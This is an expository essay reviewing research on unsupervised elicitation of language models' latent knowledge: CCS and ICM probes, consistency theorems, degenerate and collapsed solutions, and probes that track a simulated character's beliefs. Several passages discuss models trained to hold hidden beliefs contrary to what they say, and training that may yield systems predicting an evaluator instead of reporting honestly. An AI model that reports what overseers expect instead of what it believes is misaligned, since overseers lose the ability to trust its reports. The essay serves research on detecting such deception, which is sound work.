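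*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a version of ICM that repairs contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident about and changing the linked labels to match. If the model is confident but wrong, this can replace correct labels with incorrect ones.

### Any feature of the questions can pass the CCS check

CCS requires only negation-consistency and confidence, so the count above suggests very many features should pass. Farquhar and colleagues prove this in two theorems.

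Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It can be completely arbitrary. Define a probe by

*p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*

The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, which is also 0 because one of them is always 0. The probe's final answer is the average of *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), which is *h*. So every way of answering the questions has a probe with a total loss of 0.

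For example, let *h* be 1 if the question mentions an animal:

| Question | *h* | *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

This is consistent with the original case for CCS, in which a probe for "mentions an animal" failed because it gave both halves of a contrast pair a value near 1. The probe in the table tracks a slightly different property. It gives a high value to texts that mention an animal and end in "Yes", and to texts that mention no animal and end in "No", so its value flips between the two halves of each pair, just as truth does. Any property of a question can be combined with the last word in the same way, so flipping is much less distinctive than it first appears.

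The other theorem shows that the loss can't distinguish truth from other answers among imperfect probes either. This covers all real probes, which never reach a perfect loss because their outputs always lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any probe *p* and any set of answers *g*, there is a new probe that answers according to *g* and has the same loss as *p*. It keeps *p*'s outputs wherever *p*'s answer already matches *g*. Everywhere else, it replaces *p*(yes) with 1 − *p*(yes) and *p*(no) with 1 − *p*(no).

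The proof uses a corrected confidence loss. The original rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, for no good reason, so Farquhar and colleagues square the smallest of *p*(yes), *p*(no), 1 − *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no). Replacing each output *p* with 1 − *p* only reorders these four numbers, so the confidence loss stays the same. The consistency loss also stays the same, because it is the square of *p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1 and the replacement only changes the sign of that expression.

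With the earlier outputs of 0.8 and 0.3, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the corrected confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The replacement changes the outputs to 0.2 and 0.7. Both losses stay the same, but the probe's average falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and its answer changes from "yes" to "no". Swapping the two outputs would also reverse the answer without changing the original loss. We already saw that reversing every answer leaves the CCS loss unchanged. The theorem shows that reversing the answers to individual questions does too.

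### What the theorems leave open

The theorems cover every function from texts to probabilities, whereas CCS uses a weighted sum of activations. A weighted sum can't produce every set of answers once there are more questions than numbers in the activations, so CCS can't express many of the arbitrary probes. Even if it can express a probe, training might never find it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both points.

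In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues respond that the burden of proof should be on the other side, since nobody has shown that linear probes should find knowledge and few other things. In their experiments, linear probes picked up irrelevant features that the researchers had planted, so these probes can find at least some rivals to knowledge.

One reader of the post asked how a probe for a planted word could pass the consistency check when the word appears in both halves of a pair. The answer in the discussion was that the probe detects the combination of the planted word and the pair's ending, which language models seem to represent along a separate direction. Normalisation doesn't remove that direction, because the combined property is high for some "Yes" texts and low for others.

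CCS could still work, but the theorems show that the loss wouldn't be the reason. Success would depend on which features are easy to find in the activations, and researchers have to establish that by experiment.

### Twenty probes for one loss

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) looked for multiple solutions among the linear probes that CCS trains. He trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each new probe's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones so that it couldn't reuse the same weighted sum.

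For UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% on the second run, and only slightly further by the twentieth. If CCS had found the only direction that tracks truth, accuracy should have collapsed after the first run. Combinations of these probes often worked well too. Roger concluded that picking out the direction of the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, far more than the few Burns had hoped for.

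Burns replied in the comments that 20 directions don't necessarily give 20 different sets of answers. In a toy case from the same discussion, the activations are two numbers, with every true text at (1, 1) and every false text at (−1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is orthogonal to one that uses only the second, but the two agree on every text. Burns suspected that something similar explained Roger's results. This is at least partly right for the datasets Roger used, since two probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on at most 17% of the questions.

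The two probes in the toy case give opposite answers on a new text that lands at (1, −1), and the earlier data gives no reason to prefer either answer. Roger didn't measure how often his probes disagreed on unfamiliar questions, so his experiment shows that many good directions exist but not how many different concepts they represent.

Burns also found that removing a single direction, the difference between the average true text and the average false text, reduced accuracy to chance. He took this as a hint that there is only one truth-like feature. However, another commenter argued that such a direction nearly always exists when a linear probe works well. If so, the result is little evidence either way.

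Roger also found that untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, after he used one bit from the labels to orient them, as the original evaluation did. Trained probes were clearly better, but a fair part of their accuracy comes from the activations alone, not from training on the loss. On new questions, the trained probes' CCS loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe gets by outputting 0.4 for everything. These probes were often accurate even though they violated the constraint that was supposed to produce that accuracy.

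### The same result in other settings

Machine learning researchers had met this problem before, in work on disentangled representations. This work tries to recover the separate factors that produced unlabelled data, such as photographs, with one number for each factor. Researchers usually require the recovered numbers to be statistically independent, which again constrains how the outputs relate to one another.

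Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this can't work for arbitrary data. Suppose two independent factors, *a* for a car's position and *b* for the brightness of the scene, each follow a standard bell curve. Now define

*u* = (*a* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*a* − *b*)/√2

*u* and *v* are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve, but changing *u* alone both moves the car and changes the brightness. A world built from *u* and *v* would produce the same photographs as a world built from *a* and *b*, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is the natural one. For factors with other distributions, the proof converts each one to a bell curve, mixes them by a similar rotation, and converts them back. There are infinitely many suitable rotations.

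They note that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data has structure that a well-chosen method could exploit. But they trained more than 12,000 models and couldn't reliably identify the good ones without labels. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) report that the choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in the models' scores. Random seeds and settings seemed to matter more. This is roughly what we would expect if many solutions satisfy each objective about equally well.

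In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem that applies similar reasoning to training with feedback. They consider an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such as an engineer who labels one set of programs correctly but would miss subtler bugs in later ones. As with the correctly labelled essays, two rules then fit the training data. The system could report its own best guess or predict the engineer's verdict. A training method that selects systems only by their training performance may therefore produce a system that follows either rule.

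The title is stronger than the result. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a method can't guarantee honesty, but it could still produce an honest system nearly every time. Real training methods also favour some solutions over others, so the remaining question, as with CCS, is which solutions they favour.

### Would richer constraints be enough?

A natural reply is that negation-consistency is an unusually weak requirement and researchers should add more requirements. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their theorems cover only the CCS loss. The count for the essay also somewhat supports this reply, because going from negation-consistency to full consistency cut the number of possibilities from 2¹²⁸ to 8.

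Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, try something like this with a method called LOVER. A language model writes several solutions to a problem, say ten. The researchers make two texts from each solution, one ending "This is a true answer" and the other "This is a false answer", and train a small network on the model's activations under three rules. Suppose the ten solutions arrive at four different final answers. Then the rules cut down the possible labels for this problem as follows:

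| Rule added | Sets of labels left |
|---|---|
| None (20 texts) | 1,048,576 |
| The two texts for a solution get opposite labels | 1,024 |
| Solutions with the same final answer get the same label | 16 |
| Exactly one final answer is correct | 4 |

The last rule eliminates the rivals from Farquhar and colleagues' proof. "Mentions an animal" is a property of the question, so it would mark all four answers correct or all four incorrect. But the rules still allow four coherent sets of labels per problem, one for each candidate answer. "The answer that most solutions reached", "the largest number" and "the answer a careless student would give" all pass every check. For 100 such problems, the rules allow 4¹⁰⁰ coherent sets of labels, or about 10⁶⁰.

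LOVER works fairly well. On the GSM8K maths problems with a small Mistral model, it answered 53.1% correctly, compared with 43.8% for a majority vote and 61.2% for the same network trained on correct labels. The rules contribute to this. When LOVER picked the answer with the single highest-scoring solution, removing the exactly-one rule reduced accuracy from 50.4% to 38.1%. When it added up the scores of all the solutions that reached each answer, removing the rule reduced accuracy by only about three points, because this version also favours frequent answers. Wang and colleagues describe LOVER as an improved, weighted form of voting, which seems accurate, since the rules shape the scores while the activations and the frequency of each answer decide between the candidates.

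Adding constraints can also rule out the correct labels. The exactly-one rule assumes that one of the candidates is right, but with a Qwen model on GSM8K, at least one of ten solutions was right for only about 91% of problems. For the remaining 9%, the correct labels would mark every candidate false, which the rule forbids. Requiring full logical consistency might be even riskier if the aim is to find what a model believes, because a strict enough check could reject the model's actual beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that even approximating fully coherent probabilities is computationally intractable in general, and they doubt that a very capable system would have them.

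There is also a limit to how far any collection of rules can narrow the answers. The supervisor wants rules she can rely on without knowing the answers, so they have to hold however the answers turn out. If she can't already exclude a possibility, such as the essay being unsound, the answers that would be correct in that case satisfy all of her rules. The rules therefore leave at least as many sets of answers as there were possibilities to begin with. To leave fewer, she needs a rule that would be wrong in one of those cases, and she can trust it only if she knows that case isn't the actual one. The TruthfulQA check that gave four false answers the same label was a rule of this kind.

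This limit applies to sets of answers, whereas premise 2 is about the features available in a particular model. A model might represent only a few of the coherent possibilities, in which case a few checks and labels could be enough to identify the intended concept. But there is no logical reason to expect this, so premise 2 has to be supported by evidence about what models represent.

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that CCS won't be directly useful for alignment above 95%, and the chance that unsupervised consistency methods in general won't be at 70%. They would reconsider if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes to others, or proposed a loss whose structure gave a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge. Such a loss would probably have to build in some fact about how models store knowledge,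 because the rules of consistency apply equally to every coherent point of view.

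## Degenerate solutions: passing the checks without tracking anything

A marker who writes "good" on every essay passes the padding check, because the long version of each essay gets the same verdict as the short one. These verdicts are a degenerate solution, a set of answers that satisfies the constraints but carries little or no information about the inputs.

The marker who approves everything gives the supervisor zero bits of information about each essay. If half of the essays are polished, a marker who judges by polish gives her one bit about each, as much as she would get from a marker who judges by soundness if half were sound. But she learns whether the essay is polished, when she wanted to know whether it is sound.

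Degenerate solutions are usually easier to deal with than rivals like polish. The supervisor can be suspicious of a thousand "good" verdicts in a row without knowing any correct answers. Researchers have remedies for most degenerate solutions, but each remedy assumes something about the task.

### A trivial solution for every method

CCS has two. One is the probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, for which the confidence term adds 0.25 per question. More generally, a probe that outputs the same number *c* for every text has a total loss of

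(2*c* − 1)² + *c*² = 5*c*² − 4*c* + 1

which is lowest at *c* = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. A probe that separates the two halves of each pair can get close to 0, so the full loss favours it over any constant.

Outputs near 0.5 can still be informative. A probe that gives 0.51 to true texts and 0.49 to false ones has a loss of about 0.24, but it answers every question correctly. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Fry and colleagues, who made CCS more accurate even though their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5. This suggests that we shouldn't read the outputs as probabilities, and that a probe with a high loss isn't necessarily degenerate.

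The other trivial probe responds only to the last word, so it answers "yes" to every question. The confidence term can't exclude this probe because its outputs are as confident as possible, so Burns and colleagues need normalisation.

For ICM, the trivial solution is to give every claim the same label. If every example in the prompt is labelled True, a language model will probably predict True for the next claim. Take the earlier four claims about honesty and hacked tests, and suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when all four are True. With *α* at 50, mutual predictability contributes 50 × 4 × ln 0.95, or about −10. The two contradictory pairs subtract four points, so the total is about −14, which is higher than the −21 for the sensible labelling. With these made-up probabilities, the penalty for contradictions doesn't rule out the trivial solution without the repair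 step.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes the logical checks as a way to rule out degenerate labellings. For maths problems, the published check is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. This rules out labelling everything True but not labelling everything False, since two different answers can both be wrong. The search therefore probably avoids the all-False labelling because of the model's own judgement of which solutions are correct.

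The checks also work only if the dataset contains claims that can conflict. If the supervisor wants a separate verdict on each of a thousand unrelated essays, no two verdicts can contradict each other, so the checks exclude nothing. She could ask for comparisons between essays instead, but if she requires exactly one of "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" to be true, she is assuming there are no ties.

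A model trained only for invariance can ignore its input, for example by answering "5" to every question, with or without pressure from the user. Google DeepMind's consistency training avoids this because its target is the model's original response to the clean prompt, which a constant answer wouldn't match. As a result, the model also keeps its original errors.

### Collapse in representation learning and self-training

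This problem with invariance is familiar from self-supervised representation learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data to turn each input into a useful list of numbers. A common approach is to make two altered copies of each photo, for example by cropping or recolouring it, and train the network to produce similar numbers for both. A simple loss is the squared distance between *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′), where *f* is the network and *x* and *x*′ are the two copies. A network that outputs the same numbers for every photo has zero loss, an outcome researchers call collapse.

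One remedy is to also train the network to give different photos different numbers. Another is to penalise it when its outputs vary too little across a batch of photos. Both can prevent complete collapse, but the first trains the network to give different numbers even to two photos of the same cat. Neither specifies what the outputs should vary with, so if both copies of a photo keep its overall colours, the network can do well on either objective by recording mostly colour.

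Language models can collapse in a similar way when they train on their own answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studies this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer serves as the label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise, so if 20 of the 32 solutions reach that answer, the average reward is 0.625. The updated model then labels the next batch of problems in the same way.

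The reward measures only agreement, so a model that answers "12" to every problem would get the maximum. On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy on separate competition problems still roughly matched that of training with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose about as fast as with correct answers until between 400 and 600 steps, then fell sharply. The reward jumped at about the same time. Afterward, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem.

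Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting on a wider range of models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* and found that it helped only those with extra maths training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, but after 500 steps collapsed towards a single output.

The reward can work even though a constant answer maximises it, because the model starts far from that solution. While the model is still trying to solve the problems, agreement is a reasonable sign of correctness. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace verified answers, and in particular whether the errors in the votes have a component shared across a batch of problems. Scattered errors should partly cancel, whereas a shared error pushes the model the same way on every problem. According to the paper, the broader question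 of when label-free training works is unsettled.

A model can also maximise agreement on each question separately. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the model towards whichever answer it already finds most likely, right or wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) models this process as a race between the leading answers and predicts, before training starts, which questions are still undecided. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on problems from AIME 2024, a maths competition, in which agreement rose much faster with majority labels than with correct ones, but accuracy didn't improve to match.

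These locked-in answers still depend on the question, so they aren't degenerate. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems from AIME 2024, the model settled on a fixed answer for each of nearly all the problems, and its accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that a small set stops providing a training signal once each problem has a stable majority answer, while a large set keeps supplying new problems, so giving them all the same answer becomes the easier way to increase the reward.

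Shafayat and colleagues also test three ways to avoid collapse:

| Remedy | Result | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when accuracy peaks on a small labelled set | Close to the best accuracy on the other test sets | Correct answers to about 1% of the problems |
| Take all the votes from the original model | Stable training with similar accuracy | The original model's majority is usually right |
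| Keep only the third of problems with the most agreement | No collapse in three passes through the data | Agreement is a sign that the model can solve the problem |

The first remedy reintroduces labels. The other two don't need them, but they would preserve an error that the original model makes confidently and often.

Rahman and colleagues instead gave a small Llama model further training on maths text and then on worked reasoning. The model then improved under majority voting, although an off-the-shelf version hadn't. But they kept only worked examples with correct final answers, so this approach also relies on correct answers, but at an earlier stage.

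The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) covers more elaborate safeguards, such as discarding uncertain votes or intervening before the model settles on a wrong majority answer. It concludes that these safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Questions without a definite answer

Burns and colleagues point out that the confidence term in CCS can be read as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. This suits arithmetic but not every question a supervisor might ask. For the statement "Taxes should be higher", a probe that takes either side with complete confidence has a lower loss than one that outputs 0.5 for both the statement and its negation. The confidence term therefore rules out the trivial solution of outputting 0.5 for every statement, but also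 penalises that output where it may be the most sensible response.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods can tell questions with objective answers from questions without them. They mixed solutions to school maths problems with political claims typical of liberals or conservatives, which they had edited so that none was objectively right or wrong. Ideally, correct solutions would get high truth scores, incorrect solutions low ones, and political claims scores in between.

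The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, measures this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let *G* be the scores on the maths solutions, *P* the scores on the political claims, and *X* an equal mixture of the two. Then

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

Var(*X*) = ½ Var(*G*) + ½ Var(*P*) + ¼ (mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²

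If half of the maths scores are +1, half are −1, and every political claim gets 0, relative confidence is 100%. If the maths and political scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, meaning it was about as confident on the political claims as on the maths, or did worse. (Easy-to-hard methods train on easy labelled cases and rely on the result carrying over to hard ones.) Some of these methods still ranked a correct maths solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time.

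Low relative confidence doesn't always mean overconfidence, because the last term in Var(*X*) grows as the two averages move apart. Suppose the maths scores average +1 and the political scores average −1, each with a variance of 0.1. Relative confidence is then only about 5%, even though the scores hardly vary within either group. Something similar happened with CCS, which separated the examples by their source dataset. Canavan and colleagues explain the very poor results of some methods this way. Bootstrapping failed differently, because it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

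Bootstrapping and the easy-to-hard probe don't use the confidence term, so it can't be the whole explanation. The easy-to-hard probe learned from comparisons of numbers, where every example has a definite answer, and the bootstrapping prompts contained only positive and negative labels. Both methods therefore build in much the same assumption through their data. A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the political claims, did well on the same test, but someone first had to decide which claims were political. The mixture is also rather artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and maths and politics are probably easier to tell apart than clear and borderline essays.

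### Training sets with only one kind of answer

Normalisation appears to require a training set that contains both correct and incorrect claims. In the earlier example with one number per text, the ending "Yes" contributed 5, the ending "No" contributed 1, and truth added or subtracted 1. Now suppose the correct answer to every question is "yes". Every "Yes" text is at 6 and every "No" text is at 0, so subtracting each group's average leaves 0 for every text. Normalisation has removed the effect of truth along with the effect of the ending, because the two always went together.

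If the correct answer is "yes" for a share *s* of the questions, truth contributes a variance of 4*s*(1 − *s*) after normalisation. This is 1 for a balanced set, 0.36 when *s* is 90%, and about 0.04 when *s* is 99%. As the set becomes less balanced, truth varies less across the dataset relative to everything else the activations represent, even though it is just as clear in the individual texts. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the labels in their experiments, but doing so would normally require knowing the labels.

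When Canavan and colleagues trained on only correct solutions to the school maths problems, CCS and the method based on the direction of greatest variation did significantly worse than with balanced data, as expected. When they trained on only incorrect solutions, both methods did about as well as with balanced data, or better. This second result is surprising because the formula is symmetric, so training on only incorrect claims should be as bad as training on only correct ones.

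The researchers call this surprising. One possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more than correct ones. Some are obviously wrong and others contain a single slip, so the activations might still vary with something close to correctness after normalisation. The experiment doesn't test this, and relying on the effect elsewhere would be risky.

Imbalance is probably common in practice, because people often want to detect rare failures among mostly acceptable cases. In the same study, the researchers tried to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets that were 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sets, ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. It did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model but 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Imbalance was only part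 of the difficulty, since many methods also did poorly on balanced data, where features such as length interfered.

One could rebalance the training set using a weak classifier's guesses at the labels, but if that classifier responds to polish, the set will be balanced by polish.

### The rivals that remain

Even if all of these remedies work perfectly, they remove only two of the sixteen essay-marking rules that pass the padding check. Under that check, a verdict can't depend on length, so a rule can use only whether the argument is sound and whether the prose is polished. These give four combinations, and a rule can mark each one "good" or "not good", which makes 2⁴ = 16 rules. The two degenerate rules give every essay the same verdict. The other fourteen include "sound", "polished" and the labeller's rule, "sound or polished".

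The supervisor could also require that exactly half of the essays pass. If the four combinations are equally common, six rules remain: "sound", "polished", "either sound or polished but not both", and the reverse of each. The requirement excludes the labeller's rule, which approves three-quarters of the essays. It would also exclude the intended concept if the share of sound essays weren't exactly half. The "polished" rule still passes because polish divides this set as evenly as soundness does.

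## Coherent viewpoints: what a simulated character or the labeller believes

A marker who judges essays by their polish would struggle if the checks became more demanding. The supervisor could also ask whether each step of an essay's argument follows from the one before, and verdicts based on the prose would sooner or later contradict the answers to that question. The rule "true according to this person" is much harder to exclude. If the person's beliefs are consistent with each other, the rule satisfies every logical constraint that the truth satisfies.

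A sailor might think whales are fish and work out what follows. The table compares his beliefs with the truth and with an arbitrary feature like those in Farquhar and colleagues' proof.

| Statement | Truth | The sailor | Mentions fish, reversed by "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whales are fish | false | true | true |
| Whales are not fish | true | false | false |
| All fish have gills | true | true | true |
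| Whales have gills | false | true | false |
| Whales do not have gills | true | false | true |

All three columns give opposite values to a statement and its negation. The last column fails a stricter check, because it marks "Whales are fish" and "All fish have gills" true but "Whales have gills" false. The sailor passes both checks, even though he is wrong about four of the five statements. More rules of logic won't reveal his errors, because his beliefs could all be true together, which is all that such rules require.

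The same goes for a believer who is unsure. If he is 70% confident that whales are fish and 30% confident that they aren't, the two numbers sum to 1 whether or not his confidence is reasonable.

Features like this also help language models predict text. The training text comes from people who disagree about many things, and knowing what someone thinks makes it easier to predict what they will write next. This is the main reason Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with richer constraints to have the same problem. They suggest that better constraints might remove silly features, but not features that represent the beliefs of other people the model can simulate.

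### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with IMDb film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify each review as positive or negative. In the ordinary version, each input was a review followed by one of the two labels.

The modified version introduced a character called Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. Each example gave the review, then a sentence with Alice's opinion, then the question "What do you think?" The answer was positive in one half of each contrast pair and negative in the other. The researchers chose Alice's opinion at random, so it carried no information about the review.

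The researchers trained CCS probes and two other unsupervised methods, using 50 random seeds for each. Without Alice's opinion in the text, the methods classified the reviews well. With it, they predicted her opinion accurately but not the review's sentiment. The model still represented the sentiment, though. When the researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the activations, the texts separated first by Alice's opinion and then, within each group, by the review's sentiment.

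T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similar pattern, but the pattern was equally clear only when the text repeated Alice's opinion emphatically and several times.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that they don't know whether the probes had found Alice's beliefs. The prompt gives Alice's opinion of the review as "positive" or "negative" and ends with one of the same two words, so a probe that only detects whether the words match would get exactly the same results. In the prompt, everyone also copies Alice, so the probe might be tracking which ending the model expects. CCS missed the intended concept in all three cases, but this is an example of a coherent viewpoint only if the probes found Alice's beliefs.

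### Alice and the companies

Another experiment uses DBpedia, a collection of short texts in fourteen categories such as companies, animals and films. The task is to choose the right topic for a text from two options. The prompt starts with a few worked examples that Alice has answered. In the modified version, she answers correctly except when the topic is a company, and the prompt includes an explanation that she always gets these wrong because she doesn't like capitalism. Alice hasn't yet answered the final example, so here the probe can't simply match a word to her answer.

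Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that followed Alice perfectly would get all of these wrong and the rest right, so overall accuracy would be 50% whichever output was taken to mean "true". Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other categories to decide which output meant "true".

Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on the other topics. The two other unsupervised methods mostly stayed accurate on companies, although the activations formed four clusters that a method could have split by topic or by Alice's answer.

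This is better evidence that probes can detect a character's viewpoint, since nothing in the text reveals her answer to the final example. But her viewpoint is simple enough to describe fully as "the correct answer, reversed for companies", and the prompt nearly states this rule. The sailor's beliefs about whales would require more from a model, because one mistake affects the answers to many other questions.

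### Truth with something added

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a probe might find instead of truth. For probes trained on labels, the examples include "true and easily verified online", "true or asserted in textbooks", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". A training set that rules all of these out is hard to build, because researchers can confidently label only statements whose truth is fairly uncontroversial. If some labels are wrong, a probe for what people commonly believe might even match the labels better than a probe for truth would.

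They argue that CCS has the same weakness and suggest "true and commonly believed" as a rival. Let *x* be a statement and *P*(*x*) the claim that it has some further property, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and *P*(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*(*x*)) = 1

This is correct, but I don't think it shows quite enough.

CCS compares a probe's outputs on a sentence and its negation, which should sum to 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would break this rule on "Scandium has the atomic number 21", a true sentence that most people have no opinion about. The property applies to neither the sentence nor its negation, so the probe would output 0 for both. To satisfy the rule, the probe would have to track one property on ordinary sentences and a different one on negated sentences. The theorems allow such a probe, but it is less clear why a model would represent that combination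 of properties.

The belief of a single opinionated person needs no such adjustment, so "believed by person X" is a stronger rival than most of the compound ones. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that checking all the laws of probability would rule out some properties, but they don't think it would come close to isolating truth.

Their experiments on LLaMA 30b showed a more basic failure. Probes trained on labelled statements were 81–83% accurate on a set of scientific facts but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of such facts. CCS probes trained on pairs of a statement and its negation reached a very low loss but were 50–57% accurate. At two of the three layers reported, these CCS probes averaged about 0.97 or more on ordinary sentences and about 0.04 or less on negated ones. They had mostly learned to detect negation, which normalisation was supposed to prevent. Since they hadn't found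 anybody's viewpoint, the result is evidence against CCS but not much evidence about coherent believers.

### Do models keep different people's beliefs apart?

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) directly studied how models handle characters who believe different things. They gave the model short stories in which, for example, two restaurant workers each fill a container with a different drink, then asked what one of the workers believes a container holds.

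Researchers found that Llama-3-70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the markers for the character and container alongside the drink. When asked about a character and a container, the model uses these markers to look up the right drink. To test this, they copied activations from one story into another. At certain layers, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", the other drink in the story that received them. Beer was not the correct answer to either story's question, so the copied activations must have contained something like "the first drink mentioned" rather than the name of a drink.

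This is good evidence that the model tracks who knows what, at least in the 80 stories used for each test, for which it had already answered the questions correctly. But the model looks up a character's belief to answer a question about it. A CCS probe needs a feature that separates statements of all kinds by whether the character believes them, and the experiment doesn't show that one exists.

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes a 2024 study that comes closer. Researchers trained probes on two smaller models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, using stories in which the main character has a false belief. The probes could separately recover what the character believed and what was true. The representation of the character's belief was sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt, while the representation of the facts was fairly stable. That difference might help tell the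 two apart, although the representation of a character's belief could be just as stable if the character appears in every prompt.

A network can keep track of many agents without using much room. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences produced by artificial agents reacting to each other. Each agent had a hidden state, and the network learned to keep its estimate of each agent's state in a separate part of its activations. Overwriting one estimate had about 98% of the expected effect on the network's predictions.

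For ten components with three states each, a joint estimate covering every combination needs 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, whereas ten separate estimates need only 20. These estimates are the network's beliefs about the agents, not the agents' beliefs about the world, and Ehrlich and colleagues didn't test pretrained language models. They also found that the estimates are not always separate when the network receives a less detailed record of the agents' behaviour.

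Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found some encouraging evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a probe trained on labelled facts to score falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning the model to play the character raised these scores by only 0.05, so its representation of the facts hardly changed even though it spoke in character. Farquhar and colleagues had said they would reconsider their pessimism if someone showed that models store their own knowledge differently from other people's, and this result is partial evidence that they do.

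However, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, so they must have scored around 0.38 before it. They may just be subtler than the falsehoods used to set the scale, but the probe could also be responding partly to how often people have asserted a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

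Some kinds of training do move the scores. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. This training raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and similar topics by 0.28, and the model defended such claims 56% of the time when challenged. If training can change a model's apparent beliefs this much, the line between its own beliefs and those of a character it has learned to play may not be very sharp.

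Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. Cooney tested detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

### The supervisor is a believer too

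The supervisor who marks the essays also has beliefs, and representing them would help a system trained on her labels predict those labels. Unlike the sailor, though, she contradicts herself. She might mark a polished but unsound essay "good" and then, when asked to look closely at the third step of the argument, agree that it doesn't follow. By "good" she means that the argument is sound, so she can't be right both times. Consistency constraints therefore exclude the literal form of the labeller's rule, which predicts everything she would actually say.

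Asking several people doesn't solve this, even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three markers judge the same essay:

| Marker | The argument is sound | The prose is polished | Sound and polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes |
| Second | yes | no | no |
| Third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

No single marker has made a logical mistake, but the majority accepts both parts of a claim and rejects the whole. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma, and it isn't limited to majority voting. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent group verdicts on questions like these if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, gives everyone equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. So "what most people believe", another of the rival concepts Levinstein and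 Herrmann raise, can also fail a strict enough consistency check.

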